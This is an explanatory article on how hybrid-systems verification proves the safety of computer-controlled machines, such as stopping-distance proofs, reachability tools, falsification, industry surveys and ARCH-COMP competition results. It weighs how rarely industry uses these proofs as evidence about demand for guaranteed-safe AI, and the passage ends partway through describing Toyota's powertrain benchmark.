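# Why industry rarely uses hybrid-systems verification, and what that suggests about demand for guaranteed-safe AI

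## What does a hybrid-systems proof show that a simulation cannot?

Hybrid-systems verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer-controlled machine meets a requirement in every case that a model of the machine allows. A hybrid system combines software that makes decisions at separate moments with physical parts that move continuously, as in cars, aircraft, trains, robots and medical devices. Engineers call the physical part the plant, and the software that reads the sensors and commands the plant the controller. Research tools for proving things about hybrid systems have existed since the 1990s. They are a small part of formal methods, the wider family of mathematical techniques for checking designs and code, much of which deals with software or circuits and involves no physics.

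Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI involve a similar guarantee, in which a verifier would check an AI system's behaviour against a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Experience with hybrid-systems verification of engines and brakes is therefore some evidence about guaranteed-safe AI, but comparing the two first requires understanding what a proof about a machine establishes.

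In open-loop analysis, an engineer examines a controller by itself, feeding it inputs like any other program. Closed-loop analysis joins the controller to a model of the plant, so that each command changes the motion and the motion changes the next sensor reading. Whether a car brakes in time is a closed-loop question, because the answer depends on speed, grip and distance as much as on the code. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives the example of a car that keeps accelerating behind another for slightly too long. By the time it brakes, even its hardest braking cannot prevent a crash. The error was the earlier decision to keep accelerating, which looked harmless at the time and shows up only in the car's later motion.

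### The hybrid automaton

The usual way to write such a system down is a hybrid automaton, a diagram of modes joined by arrows. In Platzer's definition it has these parts:

- continuous variables, such as position and speed, with conditions on their starting values;
- modes, such as "accelerate" and "brake", each with differential equations that fix how the variables change while the mode lasts;
- a domain for each mode, a condition that must stay true for the system to remain in it;
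- guards, conditions on the arrows that determine when the system may switch modes;
- resets, which give variables new values at the moment of a switch.

A bouncing ball needs only one mode. Its height h and velocity v follow h′ = v and v′ = −g, where the prime marks a rate of change and g is gravity, and the domain is h ≥ 0. The guard is h = 0, and the reset replaces v by −cv, with c between 0 and 1, so that the ball turns round and loses some speed. (Many texts, *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* (2016) among them, call a mode's domain its "invariant". The invariant of a proof, explained below, is something else.)

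A run of the automaton alternates between stretches of continuous motion and instantaneous jumps. A state is reachable if some run leads to it from a permitted starting state, and the reachable set contains all such states. The system is safe if the reachable set and the unsafe set have no state in common, which is how Mitra frames the question in *Lecture 7 and Tutorial 4*, a set of teaching slides on verification.

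### Testing, verification and falsification

The clearest definitions of the competing activities are in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016), a survey whose first author worked at Toyota. The definitions apply to any system, with or without a plant. They use the system, a set of parameter values (such as a sensor's error), a set of inputs over time (such as the driver's use of the throttle) and a requirement. Each choice of parameters and inputs produces one behaviour.

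Testing checks whether the requirement holds for a finite selection of parameters and inputs, while verification proves that it holds for all of them, even when there are infinitely many. Falsification tools run repeated simulations to search for a single choice of parameters and inputs that breaks the requirement.

A simulation computes a numerical estimate of one behaviour, so even a large set of simulations is a form of testing. Speed and distance vary continuously, so there are infinitely many values between any two that an engineer tries. Kapinski and colleagues conclude that after any number of tests "the system remains, almost everywhere, untested". Platzer points out that one bad run is good evidence that a design is unsafe, and is useful for debugging, but a long series of good runs cannot show that the design is safe. Falsification has the same limit, because a search that finds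 no bad run may have stopped too early.

### A car that must stop in time

A car is travelling at speed v, at distance d from an obstacle. Its controller can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate b, and up to T seconds may pass before it can choose again. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the car could accelerate for all T seconds and still brake to a stop before the obstacle. The distance required follows from school mechanics.

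1. While accelerating for T seconds the car covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT.
2. A car braking at rate b from any speed w stops after w²/(2b). From the new speed it therefore needs (v + AT)²/(2b).
3. Multiplied out, that braking distance is v²/(2b) + (A/b)(AT²/2 + Tv).
4. Adding the distance covered in the first step gives the condition:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

In Platzer's model of a car approaching a stoplight, the car must pass this test before it can accelerate. The test is rearranged here, with T for his maximum reaction time. (His text prints the distance to the light with its sign reversed.) With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the first term is 40 m and the second is 1.4 × 2.01 m, or about 2.8 m, so the car may accelerate only if it is at least 42.8 m from the light.

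Suppose a designer had instead used a rule of thumb that adds the braking distance to the distance covered during the control period, giving 40 + 2 = 42 m. This is 81 cm too short because it leaves out the speed gained while accelerating. A car that accelerates when it is 42.5 m from the obstacle, as this rule allows, has 40.5 m left a tenth of a second later but needs 40.8 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s. Both rules permit acceleration at 45 m or 60 m and forbid it at 30 m. At 20 m/s, a simulation exposes the mistake only if the controller makes a decision within the 81 cm where the rules differ.

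A thousand simulations might well find a strip that wide. But a thousand runs spread evenly over speed, braking rate and control period cover only ten values of each, with acceleration and starting distance held fixed. If a flaw affects one run in ten thousand, a thousand random runs will miss it about nine times in ten, so a thousand passes don't show that the flaw is absent.

The algebraic proof covers any speed v, braking rate b and control period because it uses symbols instead of specific numbers. It also gives an exact condition for safety. Platzer shows that a braking car stays short of the stoplight if and only if its distance from the light is at least v²/(2b), which is no more than is necessary in the worst case.

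But so far the formula covers only one decision. A journey contains thousands, in an order nobody knows beforehand, and a proof has to cover them all. There are two main ways to do that.

### Proof by reachability analysis

One way to prove safety is to compute the reachable set and check that it avoids the unsafe states. The problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can compute the set exactly for every hybrid automaton. Many tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the reachable one, as *Divide and Conquer* (2017) explains. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the reachable set.

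Mitra describes a version that starts from ordinary simulations. The tool covers the starting states with a finite number of small regions and simulates from the centre of each. It then widens each simulated path into a tube that contains every run starting in that region. The width comes from a bound on how far neighbouring paths can drift apart. If no tube touches the unsafe set, the proof is complete. If one does, the tool divides that tube's starting region into smaller ones and tries again.

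The widening step turns a few samples into a statement about all cases, and the result depends heavily on how tightly it bounds the gap between paths. One of Mitra's examples is the equation x′ = −2x. A crude bound lets the gap between two paths grow by a factor of e²ᵗ, which is more than seven after one second, so the tube soon includes states that the system never reaches. A sharper calculation shows that the paths in fact converge.

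Mode switches complicate the computation of reachable states. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes the procedure: compute the states reachable within the first mode, find those that satisfy a guard, apply the reset if there is one, and continue under the next mode's equations. Because a set of states usually takes some time to cross a guard, the tool ends up with many overlapping pieces. Some techniques merge these pieces to keep the computation manageable, but each merger adds states that the real system cannot reach.

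The car shows this on a small scale. Suppose it starts 43 to 44 m from the obstacle at 19 to 20 m/s, accelerates for one period of 0.1 s, and then brakes to a stop, with A and b as before. After accelerating, it is moving at 19.2 to 20.2 m/s and is 40.99 to 42.09 m from the obstacle. The rectangle formed by these two ranges contains every state the car can be in at that moment. It also contains some states the car cannot reach, such as 19.2 m/s at 40.99 m, because a car that slow would still be farther away. The worst case in the rectangle is 20.2 m/s at 40.99 m, from which the car needs 40.80 m to stop. This one calculation therefore shows that the car stops at least 18 cm short of the obstacle from all the infinitely many starting states.

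However, it covers them for only one value each of A, b and T, and for one manoeuvre. Kapinski and colleagues note that reachability analysis of closed-loop models may not give exhaustive results over unbounded time, and the guarantees in Mitra's slides hold only up to a chosen time limit and number of mode switches. The extra states can also cause false alarms, in which a tool fails to verify a safe design.

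### Proof with an invariant

The other route is a deductive proof, a chain of logical steps that a program called a theorem prover checks and partly finds. The proof uses an invariant instead of computing the reachable set. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for one such prover, divides the work into three checks. First, the invariant must follow from the starting conditions. Second, one pass through the loop, which is a decision by the controller followed by a stretch of motion, must preserve the invariant. Third, the invariant must imply the requirement.

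The requirement is that the car never passes the obstacle, d ≥ 0. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the car would stop in time if it braked now.

The first check is an assumption that the car starts in a state where braking could still stop it in time, since otherwise no controller could help. The last check holds because v²/(2b) is never negative, so if d is at least that large, d is not negative either.

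The middle check is the hardest, and it has two cases, one for each choice the controller can make. If the car brakes, its remaining distance and v²/(2b) both shrink at v metres per second, so the car keeps whatever margin it had. If the car accelerates, the test for acceleration must have held. For the invariant to hold after t seconds of acceleration, the starting distance must have been at least v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + tv). That amount grows with t, so a car with enough room for the full period T has enough at every earlier moment.

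Both choices preserve the invariant, so it holds after any number of passes through the loop, and the proof covers a journey of any length. The proof also holds whichever option the controller chooses when the test allows both. Quesel and colleagues leave such choices open on purpose so that one proof covers many controllers, including one that accelerates whenever the test allows it, one that brakes earlier than it must, and one that reacts sooner than T.

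In KeYmaera, the user writes the model as a short program, along with the starting conditions and the requirement. *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving* (Mitsch) shows the format used by KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X, for a small car model. The central formula takes eight lines, with the invariant written beside the loop. The prover breaks the formula into smaller ones. If a differential equation has a polynomial solution, as the car's does, the prover substitutes the solution and reasons about all times t. Otherwise, it checks that the equations never push the state out of the region that the invariant describes. This leaves arithmetic over the real numbers, which an algorithm can always decide in principle, though in the worst case the computation required grows doubly exponentially.

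The problem is still undecidable on this route, so the user has to do some of the work. Quesel and colleagues say that KeYmaera looks for an invariant when the user supplies none, but sometimes needs guidance to finish. Fulton (2017) warns in another tutorial, *KeYmaera X*, that users must provide the model and sometimes help with the proof. In return, the result holds for unlimited time and for every value of A, b and T that the stated conditions allow, unlike the result for the rectangle of states.

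### What the proof takes for granted

Either way, the result is conditional, and one condition is that the tool is sound. Kapinski and colleagues call a procedure sound if it returns "verified" only when the requirement holds in every case. Platzer concedes that sound reasoning about hybrid systems is surprisingly hard, so he builds every proof from a small number of rules that logicians can check once and for all. Users still have to trust some software, because KeYmaera passes its arithmetic to outside programs such as Mathematica and Z3.

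A proof also depends on the requirement being checked. Engineers can test a system by judging whether its behavior looks right, but to verify it they need a specification, a requirement precise enough for a tool to check. The proof then establishes only that specification. A car that never moves satisfies "never pass the stoplight". Platzer points this out and adds a second theorem, that the car can get past any given point if the light is far enough along the road. Neither theorem covers a pedestrian who steps out in front of the light, because neither includes pedestrians.

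The proof applies only to the model. The stopping-distance proof assumes that the brakes always deliver b, that the sensors report speed and distance exactly, and that the controller never takes longer than T to react. If the road is too wet for the brakes to deliver b, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the car. Kapinski and colleagues regard discrepancies between plant models and real plants as inevitable, and list machining tolerances, wrong assumptions about temperature and physical effects that the modeller left out. Simulation has no advantage here, since it also runs on a model and adds numerical error. A road test does have an advantage because it involves the real brakes, tyres and weather, but it covers only the few cases that the engineers try.

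One way to catch a mismatch between the model and the real machine is to keep checking the model after the proof is done. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* describes a method called ModelPlex, which uses a proof in advance to derive simple arithmetic conditions on sensor readings and control outputs. A monitor evaluates these conditions while the machine runs. As long as they hold, the machine's behavior matches the model.

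## How much are these proofs used, and what do firms do instead?

Most of the evidence on how often engineers use such proofs comes from surveys of formal methods in general. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) interviewed people in American aerospace, and *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) used an online questionnaire. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) polled specialists in formal methods, and *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) interviewed users of a single commercial tool. None of the four gives a figure for hybrid-systems proofs, so their relevance depends heavily on what each counted as a formal method.

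| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a formal method |
|---|---|---|
| Davis | 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations | Static code analysis, model checking, theorem proving and abstract interpretation |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | 216 volunteers, mainly in Europe and North America, from August 2017 to March 2019 | Thirteen classes of technique, including differential equations and simulation |
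| Garavel and colleagues | 130 of 170 invited experts, in June 2020 | Any mathematics-based technique for specifying, developing or verifying software or hardware |
| Chiari and colleagues | Seven engineers at companies that use the tool Dezyne | Mainly Dezyne itself, which checks discrete models of control software |

### What the surveys found

The techniques on Davis's list apply mostly to software. Static analysis inspects code without running it. Abstract interpretation is a form of static analysis that calculates limits on the values a program's variables can take. Model checking explores every state a model can reach. An aerospace company that began running a static analyser on its flight code would count as a growing user of formal methods, even if it had never proved anything about how an aircraft moves.

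*Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* reports Davis's interviews with 31 people. Eighteen (58%) said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown over the previous five years. Eight reported no change, and three of them added that there was little or no use. But the abstract describes the survey as informal, and Davis picked organisations and individuals with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them. Fourteen of the 31 were experts. Eleven worked at Rockwell Collins, the avionics company where Davis worked. Since the question was about the respondent's own organisation, growth at Rockwell Collins alone could account for 11 of the 18.

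Gleirscher and Marmsoler come closest to measuring the use of hybrid methods, because they asked about each class of technique separately, including differential equations. Differential equations were the least used of the four ways of writing a specification, and the only one that more respondents planned to cut back than to expand. Among the nine kinds of reasoning, respondents had the least experience with computational engineering, which includes calculations with differential equations.

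Gleirscher and Marmsoler give two possible explanations for this. Such methods may be less well known, developed and supported by tools than methods for pure software. Or the survey may have reached mostly software and systems engineers, who need them less than control engineers do. The questionnaire's design supports the second explanation. Its computational-engineering class included ordinary simulation, which is routine in control engineering. If respondents had little experience even of that, few of them were probably control engineers, and the result is weak evidence about the people most likely to need a hybrid proof. The respondents were also volunteers. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that their advertisements may have reached 20,000 people, of whom 1 to 2% replied. Private interest was a stronger motive for using formal methods than any regulator's demand.

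Of the 130 experts Garavel and colleagues surveyed, 64% considered the effect of formal methods on industrial software practice a partial success and 29% a partial failure. Asked whether formal methods were ready for extensive industrial use, 68% chose "only to a limited extent" and 27% chose yes. Some of the successes the experts mentioned in their comments are very different from hybrid-systems proofs. They include type checking, which many programming languages do automatically, and chip design, where companies have used formal verification extensively for years.

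Davis and Garavel's team both asked what holds formal methods back, and education was the top answer in both surveys. Twenty of Davis's 31 interviewees raised it, in 27 of the 120 comments she collected. In Garavel's survey, 72% of the experts picked engineers' lack of training. But many of those experts have built careers on formal methods, which probably makes them quicker to blame engineers' training than the methods. Only 13% of them agreed that other approaches to software quality outperform formal methods. Davis also interviewed novices and managers, and seven of her 120 comments were that decision makers do not see the advantage over testing.

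Working engineers may see less need for formal methods than the experts do. Chiari and colleagues put some of Garavel's questions to seven interviewees from companies such as ASML and Philips. Five of the seven thought it possible to assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts. The sample should, if anything, lean towards enthusiasm, since the candidates were proposed by managers at Verum, which sells Dezyne and employs one of the paper's authors. All seven did see a definite benefit from formal methods for time to market. As Chiari and colleagues warn, seven people are too few for the percentages to mean much.

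Dezyne is also an example of a formal tool that succeeds in industry without modelling the physical system being controlled. Engineers describe a controller as a set of states and messages, and the tool checks the possible sequences of messages, then generates C or C++ code. In Chiari and colleagues' cruise control example, Dezyne proves in a few seconds that the controller never leaves the throttle active while the driver is using the pedals. The model leaves out the car and the regulator that sets the throttle, so the proof doesn't cover how fast the car goes or how long it takes to slow down.

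Robotics is hard to isolate in any of these surveys. Gleirscher and Marmsoler put factory robots under industrial machinery, and group mobile robots and drones with cars and trains under transportation. One expert in Garavel's survey thought the gap between research and industry was narrowing in safety-critical robotics.

The surveys suggest that hybrid proofs are among the least used formal methods, but they do not support a specific percentage. Evidence from control engineering is consistent with this. In 2016, Kapinski and colleagues described testing as the most common way to evaluate an embedded control design, and judged that no mature tool could verify detailed industrial models that include the plant.

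### From computer model to road test

Firms that build controllers already have part of what a hybrid proof needs, because they simulate the controller and the plant together. The usual tool is Simulink, in which engineers draw a system as connected blocks and then run it. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work reporting that more than 60% of engineers who simulate computer-controlled machines use Simulink.

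Many firms organise the whole project around such models, which is called model-based development. The team builds a model of the controller from the requirements, adds practical details such as how often the controller reads its sensors, then writes code from the model or generates it automatically. Kapinski and colleagues say this approach is attractive because an error costs less to fix in a model than in the finished product.

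Testing typically begins in open loop, without the plant, and aims to exercise as much of the controller as possible. The most popular measure of coverage in the car industry is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that changing each condition alone can change the decision's outcome.

Suppose a car brakes if an obstacle is close and the car is moving, or if the driver presses the brake pedal. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

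| Test | Obstacle close | Car moving | Pedal pressed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes.

A controller can pass tests with full coverage and still cause a crash. The flawed stopping rule described earlier lets a car at 20 m/s accelerate if it is at least 42 m from an obstacle, but the car needs 42.8 m. That decision has a single condition, so MC/DC needs only two tests, and an engineer might choose one at 60 m and one at 30 m. The two tests give 100% coverage, and the controller makes the right choice in both. MC/DC doesn't detect the mistake in the physics because it measures only how thoroughly the tests exercise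 the logic.

Engineers then close the loop. Kapinski and colleagues list five kinds of test, in the order in which a project would typically reach them:

1. Model-in-the-loop testing runs the controller model against the plant model on an ordinary PC.
2. Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the controller model with the production code.
3. Processor-in-the-loop testing runs that code on the real-time computer that will control the machine, linked to a PC that simulates the plant. The two wait for each other, so the test does not run in real time.
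4. Hardware-in-the-loop testing simulates the plant in real time and exchanges electronic signals with the controller, as the real sensors and actuators would.
5. Integration and calibration connects the controller to the actual plant, where engineers tune it and check its performance. For cars and aircraft this includes road and flight tests.

The later stages add the production code, then the processor, then the real-time signals, and finally the machine itself. A hybrid-systems proof covers only the models in the first stage, so even a firm with a complete proof would still have to run four more kinds of test.

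At every stage, someone has to choose the inputs. Traditionally, a control engineer picks them from experience, for instance a sudden step in a command or whatever looks like the worst case. Kapinski and colleagues argue that today's systems are too complex for this approach and that automated methods are replacing it.

Firms use formal techniques in this process partly to generate tests. Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial tool from the maker of Simulink, uses a logic solver to find inputs that raise coverage. It can also prove properties, but Kapinski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it could not process closed-loop models. A tool with that limit can prove properties of a controller's logic but cannot show that a car stops in time. Nejati and colleagues left the tool out of their 2019 experiment because its licence forbids publishing the results of independent comparisons.

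### Falsification

Falsification is a compromise between testing and proof. It uses the same closed-loop model and precise requirement that a proof would need, but it doesn't guarantee that the model meets the requirement. A falsification tool runs a simulation, calculates a score for how close the run came to breaking the requirement, and uses that score to choose the next input.

If a car's speed must stay below 120 km/h, the score of a run is 120 minus the highest speed reached, so runs that peak at 112, 117 and 121 km/h score 8, 3 and −1. A pass/fail test would treat the first two runs as equally good, but their scores show that the second came closer to failing, so the tool tries more inputs like that one. A negative score means the tool has found a violation, and the engineer gets the exact input that caused it.

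For more complicated requirements, engineers use a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Nejati and colleagues set out the standard rules for turning such a statement into a score:

- "always" takes the lowest score at any moment;
- "at some point" takes the highest;
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores;
- "A or B" takes the higher.

One of their examples is an autopilot whose output must settle within 1% of the desired value and stay there. At any moment the score is 0.01 minus the size of the error. "Stay there" takes the minimum over all later moments, and "settle" takes the maximum over the possible settling times:

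score = max over t of [ min over t′ ≥ t of ( 0.01 − |output(t′) − desired(t′)| ) ]

A run that ends 3% away from the desired value therefore scores −0.02 or less.

These rules compare numbers without accounting for their units. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). A run with margins of 8 km/h and 300 rpm scores 8, and a run with margins of 8 km/h and 50 rpm also scores 8. Unless the user rescales the units, this progress toward breaking the engine limit does not guide the search.

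Falsification can easily find the flaw in the stopping rule. In one example, a car travelling at 20 m/s accelerates for one control period, as the rule allows, and then brakes to a stop. The score is the distance left between the car and the obstacle. From a starting distance of 45 m the score is 2.2 m, and from 43 m it is 0.2 m. Because the score is falling, the search tries shorter distances, and at 42.5 m the score is −0.3 m, which means a crash.

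Real inputs are harder to search because a driver can move the accelerator in infinitely many ways, so the tools S-TaLiRo and Breach reduce each input to a few numbers. For a ten-second run with three control points, S-TaLiRo chooses the input's value at 0, 5 and 10 seconds and fills in the rest by a method the user selects. Breach lets the user place the points unevenly to concentrate on one part of the run.

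Kapinski and colleagues tried both tools on a simplified model of an engine's fuel controller. The ratio of air to fuel had to stay within 2% of its target between 11 and 50 seconds into the run. The tools could vary the engine speed, the size and rhythm of accelerator presses, and a sensor error of up to 1%. S-TaLiRo found a violation in about 400 seconds and Breach in about 30.

Both tools can also help an engineer work out what the requirement should be. The engineer leaves a number blank, such as the largest permitted deviation. The tool proposes a value based on simulations, tries to falsify it, and revises the value until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches its limit on attempts.

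Kapinski and colleagues still called these techniques "emerging" in 2016, and the fuel controller was a demonstration. The demonstration is evidence that people in the car industry were interested in falsification, but it doesn't show that they used it routinely.

### Search against proof on the same models

Nejati and colleagues compared this kind of search with proof on 11 Simulink models from a large aerospace and defence company. The models came with 92 requirements, and the company had planted faults of kinds it had met before. They searched by hill climbing, which starts from a random input, changes it slightly at random, and keeps the change if the score falls. Each search ran for 150 rounds, and they repeated it 30 times for every requirement. For proof they used QVTrace, a commercial model checker.

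The searches found 40 violations. The model checker, QVTrace, found 23 of those and no others, but it also proved 41 requirements. It was much faster when it worked, averaging 0.6 seconds per proof, while a single search took nearly six minutes. Together the two methods settled all but 11 requirements, and Nejati and colleagues recommend using both, starting with QVTrace.

Nine of the 11 models were open loop, so most of this evidence is about controllers or components by themselves. The two closed-loop models gave very different results. One was a pair of connected water tanks with pumps, valves and sensors, controlled by simple switching logic. QVTrace proved 19 of the model's 32 requirements, so by 2019 a commercial tool could prove some requirements for a simple closed-loop system. But it found only three violations, while the searches found 11. For ten requirements it could check only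 about 90 to 260 time steps, and the faults it missed appeared later, at around 500 and 1,000 steps.

The other closed-loop model was an autopilot flying a simulated propeller aircraft through wind. QVTrace could not translate it, but the searches found violations of five of its 11 requirements. QVTrace could analyse the autopilot after the team removed the wind and replaced some continuous calculations with step-by-step ones. Nejati and colleagues point out that such changes take extra work, may alter the model's behaviour, and leave any requirement involving a removed part unchecked.

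Search did worse on a model of pure switching logic, which hands an aircraft over to its autopilot if the pilot does not seem to be in control. This model broke six requirements. QVTrace found all six, in a fifth of a second on average, but search found two of them in only one run out of 30. This is probably because a yes-or-no signal has only two scores, one just above zero and one just below, so the score does not fall as the search gets closer to a fault.

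The example closest to robotics in the set was a guidance program that keeps a drone at a safe distance from a moving target. Both methods detected that it violated both of its requirements. Neither method determined whether a small neural network with two inputs and one output met its two requirements. The searches found no violation, and QVTrace returned no verdict after running for 33 minutes on one requirement and 14 minutes on the other.

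Two of the paper's authors work for QRA, which sells QVTrace, and the search method builds on earlier work by others on the team, so each approach had someone with an interest in its success. Yet QRA itself confirmed what Nejati and colleagues call the most serious obstacle to adopting model checkers for such machines: the tools cannot readily analyse some industrial models, especially those with continuous motion.

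## Can the tools handle the models that industry uses?

In the mid-2010s, experts disagreed about whether hybrid-systems tools were ready for industrial models. *Meeting A Powertrain Verification Challenge* (Duggirala, Fan et al., 2015) proved that an engine model published by Toyota met several requirements, and concluded that the tool it used could scale to systems of industrial complexity. A year later, Kapinski and four colleagues wrote in a survey that "no mature tools exist" for detailed industrial models that capture the behaviour of a plant such as an engine. They almost certainly knew about the earlier proof, because Duggirala's team had thanked four of the five by name.

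Both statements are about hybrid-systems tools specifically, so they are more relevant than surveys of formal methods in general. Researchers test these tools on shared problems every year, but many of the problems involve only continuous change, without mode switches.

### What each tool can analyse

The tools differ mainly in which differential equations they accept. HyTech, one of the earliest, required every variable to change at a constant rate or at a rate between two fixed limits. It couldn't exactly model even the car approaching an obstacle, because the distance shrinks at a rate v that itself changes. A HyTech user would have had to approximate, for example by saying that the distance shrinks by 19 to 21 metres each second.

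SpaceEx accepts linear equations, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant or an input. The car model is linear once A and b are fixed numbers. Adding air resistance, which grows with the square of speed, makes the model nonlinear, so SpaceEx can't accept it. Flow* can handle squares and other polynomials.

| Tool | Introduced | Method | Models it can analyse |
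|---|---|---|---|
| HyTech | Mid-1990s | Reachability | Rates of change that are constant or lie between fixed limits |
| CheckMate | Late 1990s | Reachability | Linear and nonlinear equations, in models built in Simulink |
| KeYmaera | 2008 | Theorem proving | Nonlinear hybrid models, often with the user's help |
| SpaceEx | 2011 | Reachability | Linear equations, with linear conditions for switching modes |
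| Flow* | 2013 | Reachability | Polynomial equations |
| C2E2 | 2015 | Reachability from simulations | Nonlinear hybrid models, up to a time limit |
| CORA | 2015 | Reachability | Linear, nonlinear and hybrid models, and neural networks |
| KeYmaera X | 2015 | Theorem proving | Nonlinear hybrid models, with no limit on time |
| JuliaReach | 2019 | Reachability | Linear, nonlinear and hybrid models |

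The newer tools accept many of the equations in a vehicle or engine model, but a tool that accepts a model can still fail to prove anything about it.

### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The best evidence of what the tools can prove comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers run their tools on the same problems. The organisers don't rank the entrants. Developers help choose the problems, so the results may make the tools look more capable than they are. A separate team reruns many of the entries, and Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged all the tools they list to be repeatable.

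Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover linear equations. For nonlinear equations there are reports by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, and by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Their results include:

| Problem | Year | Equations | Variables | Run time in seconds |
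|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 2026 | Linear | 125,000 | CORA 1,193; JuliaReach 3,180 (at fixed time steps only) |
| Randomly generated system | 2026 | Linear | 5,000 | CORA 27 |
| Car avoiding a collision | 2026 | Nonlinear | 10 | JuliaReach 32; CORA 152; DynIbex 573 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 2025 | Nonlinear, three modes | 4 | CORA 35; JuliaReach 110; DynIbex 147 |
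| Two coupled oscillators | 2025 | Nonlinear | 5 | JuliaReach 1.5; CORA 526; DynIbex 990 |
| Power grid after a fault | 2025 | Nonlinear | 42 | CORA 311 |

Linear problems are much easier because the effects of different starting values add up, so a tool can calculate each effect separately and combine the results. In the heat problem, each variable is the temperature at one point of the block. Neither tool solved a version with a million points. The problem has no controller, no inputs and no mode switches, and Althoff and colleagues call it an academic example. The linear problems that switch modes are far smaller. One, a vehicle powertrain unrelated to Toyota's, has up to 51 variables.

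The random systems are a better guide to how a tool performs for an ordinary user. Developers often tune their tools for each problem, which most users lack the knowledge and time to do, so the organisers generate these systems on the evaluation server, where developers can't see them beforehand. CORA solved all six sizes, from 10 to 5,000 variables, in under 50 seconds each. JuliaReach gave no result for 500 variables or more. These systems have no mode switches either, and the organisers built them so that disturbances die out over time.

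For nonlinear equations, the numbers of variables are much smaller. In the collision problem, a tool must prove that a car following a planned path through one traffic scenario stays clear of obstacles and the edges of the road, despite errors in its sensors and steering. The model has ten variables, five for the car and five for the plan. Three tools proved that the car stays clear, although JuliaReach's running time is not directly comparable because it treated each disturbance as constant. The other three tools produced no result. Ariadne could not represent the changing commands, and PRoTECT could not represent a cosine. KeYmaera X had completed the relevant proof, but a bug from a recent rewrite of its code made the final check fail.

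The power grid is the largest of the nonlinear problems, with 15 variables that follow differential equations and 27 more that must balance at every moment. CORA proved that the grid recovers from a brief fault by dividing it up in a way that relied on knowledge of power systems. DynIbex could run the problem but could not reach the end with enough precision, and the other tools could not address it.

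Theorem provers do well when a requirement holds for a simple algebraic reason. One problem used in both years requires proving tight limits on the sum of three chemical concentrations. Their rates of change cancel out, so the sum never changes. In 2026 KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds for every possible reaction rate, while the reachability tools needed between 25 seconds and 1.8 hours. The coupled oscillators problem has no such simple algebraic reason to use. Geretti and colleagues report that in 2025 KeYmaera X took 54 million proof steps to cover 0.1 units of time in a simplified version, while the problem required covering 7 units.

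### How a safe design can fail verification

Kapinski and colleagues note that when a tool returns "not verified", it does not always supply a counterexample. Without one, the engineer has to work out whether the design is flawed or the over-approximation caused a false alarm.

A model of seven interacting chemicals in the 2025 competition illustrates how large the overestimate can be. The tools had to calculate a range for one chemical's final concentration. When each starting value could vary by 0.1 in either direction, JuliaReach's range was 0.031 wide and DynIbex's was 2.07 wide. Both ranges contain every value the model can reach, so the true range is at most 0.031 wide and DynIbex's is at least 66 times as wide as it should be. DynIbex still proved the requirement, which allowed any value below 5, but a tighter limit could have caused a false alarm.

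The size of the starting set accounted for most of the difference. When the starting values could vary by only 0.01, DynIbex computed a range 0.01 wide in 12 seconds. When the starting ranges were ten times wider, the computed range was about 200 times wider and the calculation took 32 minutes.

The error can grow this fast because each overestimate makes the next one larger. Many tools replace a nonlinear equation with a simpler one that is accurate over a small region, and widen the computed set to allow for the difference. A wider set covers a larger region, where the simpler equation is less accurate, so the tool has to widen the next set even more. On the coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to divide the starting set into 13 parts and add two artificial mode switches that shrank the computed set. Geretti and colleagues say the set would otherwise "explode in size".

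Dividing the starting set keeps each region small, but the number of parts rises quickly with the number of variables. Cutting every variable's range in half produces 32 parts for five variables and 32,768 for fifteen. Developers therefore have to choose which variables' ranges to divide, and this is one reason expert tuning matters so much.

### Toyota's powertrain benchmark

Toyota's benchmark, published in 2014, consists of three models of the system that controls how much fuel an engine receives. Duggirala and colleagues describe the models as similar in complexity to industrial systems, and their purpose as giving academic researchers something to test tools on. The numbering runs from hardest to easiest, so in order of increasing difficulty they are:

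- Model III, which has polynomial equations for the engine, a controller that acts continuously, and several modes of operation;
- Model II, which has more complicated engine equations and a controller that updates at separate moments, as real software does;
- Model I, which has time delays, look-up tables and components nested inside one another.

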